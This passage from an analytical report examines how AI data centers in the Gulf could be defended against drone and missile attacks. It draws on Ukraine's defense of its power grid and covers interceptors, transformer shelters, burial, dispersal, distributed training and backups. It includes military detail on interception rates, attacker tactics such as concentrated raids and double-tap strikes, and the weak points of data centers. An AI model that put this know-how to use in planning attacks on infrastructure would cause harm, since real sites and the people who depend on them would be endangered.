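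Interceptor drones need fewer positions because they fly farther. If radar detects a Shahed 20 kilometers from the center of the campus and a crew at the center launches a Sting a minute later, the two meet about 10 kilometers out, which leaves time for another attempt. One position could cover the campus, though a second would be sensible in case the first is hit. A raid of 50 drones might require 100 interceptors. That many Merops would cost $1.5 million, so finding enough pilots could be harder than paying for the interceptors. Just Security's *How Ukraine Became a Drone Superpower* reports that a two-person Sting crew shot down 23 Shaheds in a single engagement in March, but that was a Ukrainian record.

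Distance also determines where the wreckage lands. Ignoring air resistance, a drone flying at 50 meters per second travels another 500 meters forward as it falls from a height of 500 meters, and a kilometer forward if it falls from 2,000 meters. If a gun hits the drone just outside the fence, it may fall onto a transformer with its warhead intact. If an interceptor hits it 10 kilometers away, it falls on whatever is below, such as desert or a highway. A jammed drone may come down almost anywhere.

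The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, so the risk to friendly aircraft is serious. Gun crews and drone pilots need to know where those aircraft are, and a laser beam that misses its target continues past it. In February 2026 US authorities briefly closed the airspace over El Paso, Texas, in a dispute that news reports traced to the use of an anti-drone laser nearby.

Jammers can disrupt navigation for airliners and ships as well as drones. They can also affect the data center, since many networks and databases set their clocks by satellite. The data center's operator would need accurate backup clocks before anyone turned a jammer on.

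### Who may lawfully shoot?

A state controls its own airspace, and most governments let only their armed forces or police shoot down aircraft. American law treats a drone as an aircraft, so a company that destroys one without authority may commit a crime. It also bans private jamming. A data center operator in the Gulf would almost certainly need permission from the host country's military to fire and from its telecoms regulator to jam. If the weapons were American, the operator would also have to follow the US government's conditions on how foreign buyers use them.

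Ukraine lets companies that operate critical infrastructure form their own air defense groups under the air force's control. In April Ukraine's defense minister said one of these groups had shot down a jet-powered drone flying at 400 kilometers per hour, according to a headline in UNN's *Merops, tested in Ukraine, shot down over 1,000 Shaheds* (2026). A Gulf state could copy this arrangement, in which the company pays for the equipment and the military stays in charge of the airspace.

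The law of war also poses a problem for private crews, because civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under 2009 guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross, civilians keep that protection when they defend themselves or others against unlawful attack, but not when they defend a military objective from the enemy. A contractor's legal position may therefore depend on whether the data center hosts military work, which the contractor may not know.

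Companies are already selling this kind of protection. Powerus, an American firm, builds its Guardian interceptor drones in the UAE and signed a $22 million contract to protect oil and gas sites in the Middle East. The contract price is less than 0.1 percent of the cost of Stargate UAE. It may not include any interceptors, because OGN, an energy trade publication, describes Guardian as something the customer could add later.

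Impact Drones, a San Francisco startup, is marketing interceptor drones specifically to data centers. The drones would wait in sealed containers on site and launch themselves when sensors detect a threat, according to ServerNews' *Impact Drones готовит автономные дроны-перехватчики для защиты ЦОД* (2026). The company planned its first trial deliveries for the third quarter of 2026 and has no known combat record. Launching without human approval would be particularly hard to justify near an air base.

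Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) notes that Amazon's own security consists of guards, fences, cameras and alarms, which are meant to keep out intruders. If Amazon or other American companies have asked Gulf governments for air defense, they have done so privately. Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues found in *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war* that the major US partners had said little publicly since the war began, and Amazon declined to comment beyond its service updates. The companies have leverage. Winston Ma, a New York University professor, told Fattah and colleagues that without long-term commitments from Western cloud firms, the Gulf's projects could become "high-tech real estate with empty servers". Emirati officials are already planning to include interceptors and jammers in the redesigned campus.

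### Ukrainian crews and equipment in the Gulf

Ukraine sent around 200 military experts to the Middle East soon after the war began. Rustem Umerov, head of Ukraine's security council, said they included interception units protecting civilian and critical infrastructure in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait and Jordan, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine sends drone units to five Gulf countries*. In April, Zelensky confirmed that some of these experts had shot down Shahed drones themselves.

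Ukraine also reached ten-year agreements with Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE. Zelensky said Ukrainian companies would work with the three countries' armed forces "to protect specific facilities", according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Opens Defense Expertise Export in Middle East Security Deals*. He didn't name the facilities, but they could include data centers.

The equipment has been slower to arrive. In March, Wild Hornets said it wouldn't negotiate exports until Kyiv approved them. In April, Intelligence Online's *Abu Dhabi s'offre l'exclusivité des intercepteurs ukrainiens de Shahed* (2026) reported that the UAE had won exclusive rights in the Gulf to interceptors from another Ukrainian company, SkyFall, but that a severe shortage of operators and incomplete integration with Emirati defenses had delayed the first deliveries. Remote piloting might ease the shortage. Wild Hornets has begun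 supplying Ukrainian units with a system for flying Stings remotely, though a pilot in Ukraine would need a fast and reliable connection to the Gulf.

The Moshe Dayan Center describes the agreements as political signals that impose no binding financial obligations. Ukraine has proposed trading its interceptor drones for Patriots held by Gulf states, which would give each side the weapon it lacks. But the UAE, Kuwait and Bahrain were already running low on Patriots in March, and they need their remaining Patriots for ballistic missiles, which Ukraine's drones can't stop.

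## What does the defense of Ukraine's power grid show?

Russia has attacked Ukraine's power grid every winter since October 2022, and Ukraine's allies have supplied air defenses for almost as long. This is the longest record of allied air defense for fixed civilian sites. The grid also depends on large outdoor transformers, the same kind that make AI data centers vulnerable.

### Five campaigns in four years

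| Campaign | Main targets | Available generating capacity | Effect on consumers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2022–23 | High-voltage substations across the country | Fell from 38 to 19 gigawatts in the first year of the war | A nationwide blackout, then power cuts all winter |
| Winter 2023–24 and the next summer | Power plants, mostly from March 2024 | Fell to 12 gigawatts | Few cuts in winter, long ones in summer |
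| Winter 2024–25 | Power plants, the grid and gas sites | Over 15 gigawatts at the start | Some cuts, but not widespread and regular ones |
| Winter 2025–26 | One city at a time | About 11 gigawatts in mid-January | 17 hours a day or more without power in some areas |
| Autumn 2026 | Power plants and substations | About 12 gigawatts in August | Up to 16 hours a day without power in some regions |

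Most of the capacity figures come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body in Paris. The figure for late 2024 comes from DiXi Group, a Ukrainian energy think tank, and the one for August 2026 comes from Ukraine's energy minister, cited in *Russia will try and destroy the rest of Ukraine's power generation capacity* (Aris, 2026). Aris gives a prewar total of just under 60 gigawatts. The IEA's 38 gigawatts covers only available plants that operators could turn on at will, which excludes wind and solar.

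Russia opened the first campaign on October 10, 2022, with 84 cruise missiles, by Ukraine's count. It aimed mainly at the substations of Ukrenergo, the state company that runs the high-voltage grid, trying to cut power to the whole country. The United Nations Development Programme later found that the attacks had damaged or destroyed more than 40 of the 94 most important transformers in government-held territory. Russia had also occupied the 6-gigawatt Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, so part of the lost generating capacity was not due to air attack.

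The number of weapons Russia launched then grew sharply. In *How much Ukraine spends on protecting its energy system* (2025), a Business Censor investigation, a former head of Ukrenergo recalls that Russia launched about 400 Shahed drones at energy sites in the whole first winter. By late 2025 it was launching 400 in a night.

The fourth winter was the worst of the first four. *Racing against the next winter* (2026), from the Warsaw think tank OSW, reports that Russia damaged or destroyed about 9 gigawatts of capacity, more than half of what Ukraine had before the winter. In Kyiv, outages lasting several days left about 6,000 of the city's 11,000 apartment buildings without heat. Exceptional cold also contributed to the hardship. Electricity from neighboring countries covered about a fifth of consumption, and OSW judges that Russia again failed to paralyze the system.

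Repairs between attacks returned about 1.4 gigawatts to service from December 2025 to January 2026, according to Green Deal Ukraina (2026), a research project on Ukrainian energy. For the next winter, the government planned to repair or rebuild 4 gigawatts and add 1.5 gigawatts of small plants. The August figure of 12 gigawatts suggests that most of this gain had not yet appeared, or that new strikes had offset it.

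Some of these numbers are more reliable than others. The IEA's *Energy System Resilience* includes the energy ministry's count of 1,800 missiles and 50,000 drones that Russia used against energy sites in 2025. The drone figure is close to the total number of long-range drones Russia launched at Ukraine that year, so the ministry probably counted whole raids, including drones aimed at other targets. The IEA adds expertise, but it relies heavily on Ukrainian data, and Ukraine keeps many details secret while asking donors for repair money. UN human rights monitors are more independent. They counted nine waves of coordinated attacks on the power system between March and August 2024 and visited damaged plants, but they could see only a small part of the damage. Outage hours are probably the most reliable measure, since millions of people can check them.

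### What the allies sent

| System | Supplied by | First arrival | Main threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS-T SLM | Germany | October 2022 | Cruise missiles, drones, aircraft |
| NASAMS | United States, Norway | November 2022 | Cruise missiles, drones, aircraft |
| Patriot | Germany, United States, Netherlands | April 2023 | Ballistic missiles, cruise missiles, aircraft |
| SAMP/T | France, Italy | Mid-2023 | Ballistic missiles, cruise missiles, aircraft |

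Allies also sent radars, guns and older missile systems. After the first deliveries, Ukraine shot down a larger share of cruise missiles. By its own count, it shot down 43 of the 84 missiles on October 10 (51 percent) and 60 of 76 on December 16 (79 percent). But it had only a few Western batteries by then and still relied mainly on its Soviet-built systems, so practice probably explains much of the improvement.

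Patriot made a clearer difference, because Ukraine had almost nothing else that could stop a ballistic missile. In May 2023 a crew near Kyiv shot down a Kinzhal, an air-launched ballistic missile that Russia had described as invincible.

In August 2024 General Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's top commander, published interception rates for the war to that point. Ukraine had stopped about 78 percent of Kh-101 and similar air-launched cruise missiles, half of the Kalibr cruise missiles that Russian ships fire, and two-thirds of drones. It had stopped a quarter of Kinzhals but fewer than 5 percent of Iskander-M and North Korean KN-23 ballistic missiles.

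The last figure is a national rate. Ukraine had only a few Patriot batteries for a country larger than France, and Russia fired many of its Iskanders at places that none of them covered, so the figure doesn't mean that Patriot failed 95 percent of the time. A defended city can do well even when the national rate is very low. For a data center, the useful figure is the interception rate where a battery is in range and has missiles to fire, which Ukraine doesn't publish.

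Interceptors were scarce even before 2026. OSW estimates that Ukraine had received about 650 PAC-3s, Patriot's main interceptor against ballistic missiles, since 2022. If crews fire two at each target, that is enough to engage 325 ballistic missiles in three years.

### Concrete around the transformers

In 2023 Ukraine defined three levels of physical protection for substations.

| Level | Structure | What it should stop | Cost | Record |
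|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Sandbags and gabions (wire cages filled with sand or stone) | Fragments and debris | Low | In place at 90 sites by November 2023 |
| II | Reinforced-concrete shelter around a transformer | Direct drone hits, missile fragments | About $3–12 million per transformer | Withstood up to 20 drone hits |
| III | Much larger permanent structure | A direct hit by a single missile | About $105 million per contract | None finished by October 2025 |

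The count of Level I sites comes from Sheremet, in *Government*, and the costs are converted from the contract prices in the Business Censor investigation. A substation can cover dozens of hectares, so engineers used the concrete only for autotransformers, the large units that link lines of different voltages and are hardest to replace.

Level II has a good record. Energy Minister Denys Shmyhal told parliament that almost every shelter had withstood Shahed hits, with some shelters taking up to 20, according to UNN. Shmyhal had an interest in praising the program, but a parliamentary commission that criticized its management found only one recorded case in which a missile penetrated a finished Ukrenergo shelter and destroyed the transformer inside. Ukraine lost several more transformers at sites where the shelters were incomplete.

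Cost also favors the defender. The $3 million shelter cost more than the twenty Shaheds it withstood, which cost about $1 million, but it is still there for the next attack. Firing two Patriots at each drone would have cost $160 million. The shelter can't protect everything around it, though. According to the IEA, tests show that Level I and II protection cuts the damage from indirect hits by about half.

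Level III was a costly failure. Foreign partners saw no point in paying for so many of these structures before anyone had tested the design, and the government halted most of the work in 2024. By then the state reconstruction agency had committed large sums. It spent at least 16 billion hryvnias (about $380 million) on Level III in 2023 and 2025 alone, enough for more than 130 Level II shelters at Ukrenergo's prices. The parliamentary commission found that the agency paid three to four times the market price for its shelters, and anti-corruption investigators released recordings of officials discussing kickbacks on similar work at nuclear plants.

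Ukraine has since tried burying equipment. By February 2026, Ukrenergo had moved one substation into an underground bunker and was working on a second, its chief executive said in The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine moves its power grid underground to shield it from Russian attacks*.

Nobody has found a way to enclose a power plant. The head of Ukraine's reconstruction agency said that protecting one large thermal plant would take about five years and require a structure like the one over the Chornobyl reactor. An executive at DTEK, the country's largest private energy company, said only air defense could protect such plants from missiles.

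### How Russia adapted

Russia's early raids spread weapons across the whole country, which forced Ukraine to spread out its air defenses too. In the winter of 2025–26, Russia concentrated large numbers of missiles and drones on one place at a time and overwhelmed the local defenses, according to TEP's *Ukraine's Energy Infrastructure Under Siege* (2026). Energy systems collapsed in Kyiv, Kharkiv, Dnipro and Zaporizhzhia. Cheap decoy drones such as the Gerbera gave crews more targets to sort through.

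Russia also attacked equipment that had no concrete shelter. As Ukrenergo sheltered its autotransformers, Russia increasingly hit the smaller, mostly unprotected substations of regional utilities and the railways, especially near the front. The regulator hadn't allowed the utilities to charge customers for shelters, so a director who built one risked prosecution. The government set aside 6 billion hryvnias for shelters only in October 2025, after these attacks had begun. Russia avoided hitting the working nuclear reactors but destroyed transmission equipment that connected them to consumers.

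The missiles also became harder to stop. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that Ukraine's interception rate for ballistic missiles had fallen from 37 percent in August to 6 percent in September. Russia had apparently modified its Iskander missiles to dive steeply or swerve in the last seconds of flight, which can make an interceptor miss.

Russia also began targeting repair work by striking the same site twice in quick succession, a tactic known as a double tap. The second strike endangers the crews who arrive after the first and can destroy what they have just fixed. *Fix it, get hit again* (Vivdych, 2026) reported that Ukraine's energy minister said Russia was still targeting repair crews in December 2026. Shelters help less against this tactic because engineers have to leave them to work on damaged lines and switches.

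### What happened when the interceptors ran out

The Iran war used more PAC-3 interceptors in its first two weeks than factories make in a year, OSW notes. By August 2026, Ukraine was receiving a third as many ballistic missile interceptors as at the start of the year, according to an Institute for the Study of War assessment in bne IntelliNews' *The electric war*.

On the night of October 13, Russian ballistic missiles hit three power plants in Kyiv and energy sites in Kharkiv. A source told CNN that Ukraine had intercepted almost none of them because it had no Patriot missiles left (Meduza, *Kyiv has run out of missiles for its Patriot air defense systems*, 2026). President Zelensky said the raid had significantly damaged 26 energy sites and left at least 600,000 people without power (Global Rift, *The War on the Grid*, 2026). Strikes shut down three DTEK thermal plants on November 3. Four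 nights later, Ukraine intercepted only 4 of 36 missiles in an attack that included KN-23s aimed at an energy site (Golovan, *Η Ρωσία χτυπά την ουκρανική ενέργεια με βορειοκορεατικούς πυραύλους*, 2026).

From September to late November, Ukraine shot down 26 ballistic and hypersonic missiles out of an estimated 331, or 8 percent, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026). Ukraine's air force reported the 26 interceptions but didn't disclose how many missiles Russia fired, so the total is an outside group's estimate. The article also assumes that every missile Ukraine didn't intercept reached its target, though some must have missed or malfunctioned.

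Since the national rate for Iskanders was below 5 percent even in 2024, the 8 percent figure alone doesn't prove that the shortage caused the damage. The October raid is stronger evidence, because it hit Kyiv, which Patriots had defended successfully before.

Firing two interceptors at each of those 331 missiles would have taken 662, slightly more than the number of PAC-3s that OSW says Ukraine had received by spring 2026. The New Voice of Ukraine cites a Financial Times report that the Pentagon was delaying delivery of about 60 Patriot missiles, some of which European countries had already paid for. At two per target, those 60 could have stopped at most 30 more missiles, raising the interception rate to 17 percent. That would have made a difference at a few power plants but not across the country.

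The gap is likely to last. Russia can launch up to 190 ballistic missiles a month, according to Axe (2026, *How can Ukraine defend against 190 ballistic missiles a month?*). Firing two interceptors at each would take 380 a month, about seven times what Lockheed Martin was making in 2026. The United States has approved the sale of 500 PAC-3 interceptors to Ukraine for $2.1 billion, but they will arrive only after 2030 (Mukhina, 2026, *Why Ukraine’s new Patriot deal won’t solve its biggest air defense problem?*).

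The interceptor shortage changed the kind of damage more than the number of hits. OSW found that most drones carry too little explosive to destroy a large facility, and crews can usually repair the damage within several to a dozen hours. But ballistic missiles can put a plant out of service for months. DTEK's chief executive expects many of the plants Russia has hit to stay offline until at least next summer, according to EconoTimes' *Russian Strikes Will Keep Many Ukrainian Power Plants Offline Into Next Summer* (2026).

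The interceptor shortage is only part of the reason for the winter power cuts, because new interceptors can protect the remaining plants but can't restore those Russia has already wrecked. Ukraine was already 5 to 6 gigawatts short of power in August. Even without major new strikes, DiXi Group expects power shortages until the end of March 2027, with a gap of up to 6.7 gigawatts at peak hours, according to Izvestia Ukraine's *Погодинні відключення світла в Україні триватимуть до кінця березня 2027 року* (2026).

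### What carries over to a data center

Of Ukraine's defenses, Level II shelters are the most directly applicable to AI data centers. Sheltering ten main transformers at an AI campus would cost $30 million to $120 million at Ukrainian prices, or at most 0.4 percent of the $30 billion cost of Stargate UAE. A company that includes the shelters in its original design could probably build them for less. Chillers are harder to protect because they need a constant flow of outside air.

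Like a power plant, a data hall is too large to enclose cheaply once it is built. It depends on interceptors to stop ballistic missiles, and Ukraine's experience suggests that the supply may not last if the attacker can keep firing for months. Iran may not be able to sustain Russia's rate of fire, and it has divided its weapons among targets in many countries. But a Gulf defender that prepares only for the first week of a war could still run short of interceptors, as Ukraine did in the fifth year of its war.

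The grid could also withstand the loss of parts much better than an AI campus could. In January 2026 Ukraine could meet about 60 percent of electricity demand, and Ukrenergo rationed the supply through rolling blackouts. The Soviet-era system had begun the war with a large surplus of power plants, but the owners of an AI campus have little reason to buy expensive chips and leave them idle. Stargate UAE's first two buildings will provide 200 of its 1,000 megawatts of capacity, so each accounts for roughly $3 billion of the project's cost. A missile that started a serious fire in one of them could do far more financial damage than one that destroyed a transformer. Ukrenergo also keeps spare autotransformers, while replacement AI chips may be hard to find.

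Computing is easier than electricity to supply from far away. Ukraine's cross-border lines can carry only 2.45 gigawatts of imports, so a city that loses its power plants may stay dark even if Poland has electricity to spare. A cloud company can move its customers' work abroad, as Amazon did, and an AI developer can resume a training run elsewhere from its last saved copy, if another site has enough free chips. There may be no site with enough to replace a gigawatt cluster.

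Ukraine's wait for Patriot missiles is a warning to hosts that plan to buy their own defenses. Washington has to approve transfers of the missiles even from another country's stocks, and Zelensky said in late October that Ukraine had waited almost a month for a signature. He also blamed a cap on Ukraine's use of Starshield, an American military satellite network, for letting jet-powered drones reach substations, according to YAC News' *Russia halts Ukraine thermal power plants as Starshield cap bites* (2026). A Gulf state that owns its Patriot batteries would still depend on the United States for missiles to reload them, and an attacker would know when deliveries were late.

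## How much can burial, dispersal and backups do?

Air defense lowers the chance of a hit, while passive defense lowers what a hit achieves. If an attacker sends n weapons, each has a chance q of getting through, and each one that gets through does average damage D, the expected damage is

n × q × D

Halving the average damage per hit (D) helps the defender as much as halving the share of drones that get through (q). Suppose 20 drones attack a site, defenses stop 90 percent of them, and each drone that gets through does $100 million of damage on average. The expected loss is $200 million. A second layer of guns that stops half of the remaining drones would cut the loss to $100 million, and so would enough concrete and spare equipment to halve the damage from each hit.

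Hardening also saves interceptors. If a drone is expected to do $100 million of damage, a crew could justify firing three Patriots at it. If concrete cuts the expected damage to $10 million, only the first Patriot is worth its $4 million price, because it prevents $7 million of damage on average and a second prevents only $2.1 million.

Passive defense may limit damage without deterring anyone. In July, Iran fired cruise missiles at Amazon's buildings in Bahrain even though the company had already moved its customers elsewhere. An attacker can still frighten investors or publish pictures of a wrecked American building.

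### The UAE's new plan

Emirati officials began reviewing their AI plans soon after Iran's first attacks. Six people told Reuters, in a story published by The Straits Times, that by September the officials were considering almost every kind of passive defense. Four of them said a network of data centers across the country would probably replace the single campus in Abu Dhabi. Officials were considering building some data centers underground and putting the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. They were also likely to use blast-resistant concrete and add backup power and cooling. The designers were including air defenses from the start.

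G42, the Emirati company leading the project, replied that work was progressing as planned and that the details were under "continuous review". This is compatible with Reuters' report that the first phase is going ahead at the original site with some added protection and that most of the changes affect later phases. Reuters couldn't establish how close officials were to a final plan, or how it would affect the cost and schedule.

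*UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported on December 8 that the developer of the campus's first two buildings was also about to deliver a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, another emirate. Telecompaper reported that preparations for the campus's next phase had begun. It is unclear how much of that phase will be underground or at other sites.

Like the Emirati AI campus, Dubai's planned new airport may be built partly underground, according to Warner (2026) in *UAE infrastructure moves underground*.

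### What burial protects

Larry Hall, who owns a bunker company, estimates that an underground data center in the United States costs more than $2,000 per square foot, about twice as much as one above ground (Jones 2026, *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*). He also estimates that it takes more than three years to build, compared with one and a half to three years above ground. His cost estimates exclude servers, power and cooling. If a 1-gigawatt cluster needs 4 million square feet, burying it would add about $4 billion, or 13 percent of the cost of Stargate UAE. Construction in the Gulf could cost more, depending on the ground.

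Server racks can go underground, so burial would protect the most valuable part of the site. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* estimates that a 10-gigawatt cluster would need about $150 billion of server racks and $90 billion of data center construction, which makes the racks more than 60 percent of the total.

A buried data center still has to get rid of its heat. A 100-megawatt hall produces enough heat to warm 2.4 metric tons of water by 10°C every second. Pumps can carry that water through rock, but the equipment that releases the heat needs outside air. Generators also need air and an exhaust, and power lines need an entry point. An attacker who can't reach the chips can still stop them by destroying the chillers or the substation.

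An underground tank of cold water would keep the hall cool for a short time after the chillers failed. Cooling the 100-megawatt hall for an hour would take about 8,600 cubic meters, or three and a half Olympic swimming pools. An hour is long enough to save the work and shut down safely, but not to replace a chiller. Burial can therefore turn the loss of a cluster into an outage of weeks or months, which spare chillers and transformers can shorten.

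Mountains offer thicker cover than a desert bunker, but the UAE's mountains are in the north and northeast, mainly in Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah. Both emirates are closer to Iran than Abu Dhabi is, so crews defending the chillers outside would have less warning of an attack. Moving military data into the mountains would, however, strengthen the legal protection of the civilian data centers.

Philip Wray, head of property at the insurer MSIG USA, told CNN that data centers are essentially giant warehouses full of expensive equipment and that little can be done to harden them against bombs and drones (Egypt Independent). His view is fair for an existing data hall facing a ballistic missile, but too pessimistic about drones and about halls designed to be underground. Ukraine's concrete shelters have kept transformers working after repeated hits by Shahed drones.

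### How dispersal changes the odds

In the earlier example, a raid of 20 drones had a 49 percent chance of shutting down a whole campus, even though the defenses there stopped 90 percent of drones.

Now suppose the owner splits the campus into five equal sites. If the attacker sends all 20 drones at one site, it still has a 49 percent chance of success, but success stops only a fifth of the computing, so the expected loss falls to 10 percent. If it sends four drones at each site, the expected loss is 13 percent.

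This assumes that every site has defenses as good as the original campus had. One Patriot battery might cover a campus of 26 square kilometers, but it can't cover five sites spread over a country. If dispersal thins the defenses so that they stop only 70 percent of drones, an attacker that divides its drones evenly among the sites causes an expected loss of 34 percent, which is still lower than 49 percent. In this example, dispersal reduces the expected loss as long as the defenses at each site stop more than about 53 percent of drones.

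An owner can get some of the benefit of dispersal within one campus by giving each group of buildings its own substation and chillers, so that one hit can't stop them all. That costs less than buying land in five places. But it leaves all the chips in one place, where an attacker could strike every night, and it doesn't protect against the loss of a shared power line or a large missile raid.

### Can several sites work as one?

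Spreading chips across several sites is useful only if they can still do their job. Answering users' queries is easy to spread out, because a small group of chips can handle each query and every site can hold its own copy of the model. If one of five equal sites fails, the other four can take over its queries, provided that each normally runs at no more than 80 percent of capacity. Owners can use the spare chips for training and pause it in an emergency.

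Training is harder to spread across sites because all the chips must keep working from the same version of the model. In the usual method, each site processes a different part of a batch of data and calculates how the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, should change. The sites then combine their results, update the model and start the next batch.

Epoch AI worked out what it would take to spread a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 American sites on a 4,800-kilometer fiber network. Each batch takes about 5 seconds to process, so the sites have to exchange their results within a quarter of a second if communication is to add no more than 5 percent to the training time. Light travels the length of the network in 24 milliseconds, so the main requirement is capacity. For a model with 72 trillion parameters, each link would have to carry 6 petabits per second, about 30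 times as much as a large transatlantic cable.

A company could build such a network on land for about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the data centers' construction cost. A network inside the UAE would be much shorter and cheaper. Nvidia has tested a similar approach with a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single large campuses where they can get enough power, because a network adds engineering work, permits and points of failure.

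*GeoPipe* (2025), which tested training on 64 Huawei chips in three data centers, reaches a less optimistic conclusion. It calls dedicated high-capacity networks impractical and finds that slow links substantially degrade training. Much of the disagreement comes from who is doing the training. *GeoPipe* partly addresses companies that rent chips and share existing lines, whereas a Gulf government planning its own sites could lay fiber between them.

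Newer methods of training a model across several sites need far less communication. In DiLoCo, a technique from Google DeepMind, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. Combining changes every 50 steps instead of every step cuts the data sent to about a fiftieth. But the original version still makes every site wait for the slowest, so destroying one site would halt the run until engineers removed that site from it.

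*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), also from Google, removes the wait. A central program combines changes from whichever groups of chips are working and ignores the rest until they return. The team simulated 2.4 million chips, about as many as the full Abu Dhabi campus would hold, with each chip failing once a year on average. The system spent 40 percent of its time on useful work when the chips formed a single group that could drop failed chips, and 80 percent when they were divided into eight groups. With eight groups, at least some were training 99 percent of the time.

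The simulation covered ordinary breakdowns, after which chips return to service. After the permanent loss of one of five equal sites, a run would continue at about 80 percent of its former speed. The operator would also need a standby copy of the central program at another site.

An attack might cut the fiber between sites without damaging the chips. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) simulated training over a 1,000-kilometer link and measured how much missed exchanges between sites worsened the model's final error. Missing 2 percent of exchanges made little difference, and missing 10 percent raised the error by about 2 percent. Missing roughly a quarter in long outages raised it by 16 percent. The model had just 22,000 parameters, so these figures are only a rough guide to large models. Still, they suggest that a training run could survive brief cable outages but that owners should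 pay for a second route.

### Copying data and replacing chips

Data is cheap to protect because a copy is as good as the original. The saved state of a training run for a trillion-parameter model takes up about 14 terabytes. A 100-gigabit-per-second line can send it abroad in about 19 minutes, and storing it costs a few hundred dollars a month. A developer that sent a copy abroad every hour would lose little more than an hour of training if a missile destroyed the cluster.

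Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, told Jones that copying data to other regions is the cheapest way to protect it. Many companies keep their copies in the same region because transfers cost less, but he recommends paying more to send them farther away. The customers who permanently lost data at Amazon's damaged sites had no copy elsewhere, which supports his advice.

Copies of government data stored abroad limited the harm when Russia later struck Ukraine's data centers. A week before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine's parliament lifted restrictions that had kept government data inside the country. At the start of the war, agencies began copying important records to cloud data centers abroad, using suitcase-sized storage devices supplied by Amazon for some of the records.

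A 2015 Russian law on Russians' personal data kept companies such as Yandex from moving their data out of range. Such rules have a purpose, since a foreign government might seize or read data stored on its territory. Estonia found a compromise in 2017 by agreeing with Luxembourg to open a "data embassy" there, a set of servers that remain under Estonian control and have legal protections similar to an embassy's. Gulf states could make a similar agreement with an ally.

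The only way to back up a cluster of chips is to buy a second one. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the cost of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at $32 billion and its construction time at around two years. A host that lost a cluster of that size would have its models back from backups within hours, but it would have nowhere to run most of them.

A patron could help by promising backup capacity in advance. American cloud companies might agree, for example, to give a host's hospitals, banks and ministries priority at data centers in Europe if an attack shut down the local ones. Essential services need only a small part of a gigawatt campus, so this would cost far less than duplicating the campus, but it wouldn't replace the capacity lost for AI training.

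### What insurers and builders have done

Ordinary property insurance excludes war, so owners buy separate cover. The political violence policies that the broker Marsh describes can pay for physical damage, lost business during a shutdown and the cost of reopening.

That cover became scarce within weeks of the first strikes. *The cost of 'war insurance' in the Gulf has risen 1,900%* (Hoffman, 2026) reported in April that the annual premium on a $100 million policy had risen from $250,000 to $5 million, according to Joe Peiser of the broker Aon. The most cover a developer could buy for one property had fallen from $3 billion to about $100 million, which is a third of 1 percent of Stargate UAE's $30 billion cost. Insuring the whole project at the same rate would cost $1.5 billion a year, if such a policy were available.

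CNN found in August that data center insurance was still getting more expensive and that some insurers wouldn't cover certain risks. Even without a war, owners of the largest campuses struggle to buy enough insurance. *Data center values outstrip insurance capacity as AI build-out accelerates* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that up to half of a campus's value may be uninsured.

Builders have reacted less than one might expect from the insurance market. *Physical risk is intruding on the AI infrastructure boom*, published by Developments Today, describes one company's temporary pause in the region. But the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reported in September that state-backed companies kept working on the Abu Dhabi campus after taking steps to protect workers at the height of the war. Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors and said its plans for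 more than 6 gigawatts were on schedule. Governments can accept risks that private lenders refuse, so insurance is more likely to slow privately financed projects.

Most companies adding protection are building it above ground. Before the war they worried mainly about car bombs and intruders, so they bought vehicle barriers, strong doors and blast-proof windows. Arab News' *Emerging risks in the digital infrastructure push* forecasts that hardening, anti-drone systems and redundant power will add 15 to 20 percent to the cost of new Gulf data centers. For a project the size of Stargate UAE, that would be $4.5 billion to $6 billion.

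### When is concrete a better buy than interceptors?

The table compares rough costs for a 1-gigawatt site, using the prices and assumptions given so far.

| Measure | Cost | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly copies of a training run abroad | Hundreds of dollars a month for storage | Saves the model |
| 1,000 Merops interceptor drones | $15 million | Stops propeller drones |
| Concrete shelters for ten main transformers | $30–120 million | Protects transformers from drones and fragments |
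| 200 Patriot interceptors, without a battery | $800 million | Engages 100 ballistic missiles at two each |
| Burying the data halls | About $4 billion | Protects the chips |
| Spare capacity equal to a fifth of the site | About $6 billion | Replaces a fifth of the computing |

Any site should copy its data first. Transformer shelters are the next best purchase, because they protect small, vital equipment for a tiny share of the project's cost. Cheap interceptors are also a good buy against drones. They complement shelters because they can protect chillers that engineers can't enclose, while shelters protect transformers from the drones that interceptors miss.

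The choice is harder for ballistic missiles, but on price alone, Patriot interceptors are a better option than burial. Firing two Patriots at each missile costs $8 million, so the $4 billion that burial would add could pay for interceptors against 500 missiles. Burial would be cheaper only if one campus attracted more than that, and 500 is almost a quarter of all the ballistic missiles Iran had launched by early May.

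A defender can't buy 1,000 Patriot interceptors at any price in 2026, because that is more than the United States had left in late July. A new order takes at least three years to start arriving. An underground data center takes about as long to build, and its concrete will still be there after the first month of a war, when the interceptors may have run out. Burial therefore makes most sense for a new site that holds scarce chips and faces an enemy able to keep firing for months.

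It is too late to bury data halls that are already standing, such as the first two buildings in Abu Dhabi, so they are better candidates for a share of nearby Patriot coverage than sites the UAE has yet to design.

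## How can cyber defense be extended to an ally's data centers?

Interceptors and concrete cannot stop an attacker who enters a data center through its networks. Unlike a missile, that attacker can also steal or alter an AI model while the site keeps running. A patron can help defend against such attacks without sending weapons, but its specialists may need to see inside the host's networks, which the host may not want to allow.

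### What might an attacker want?

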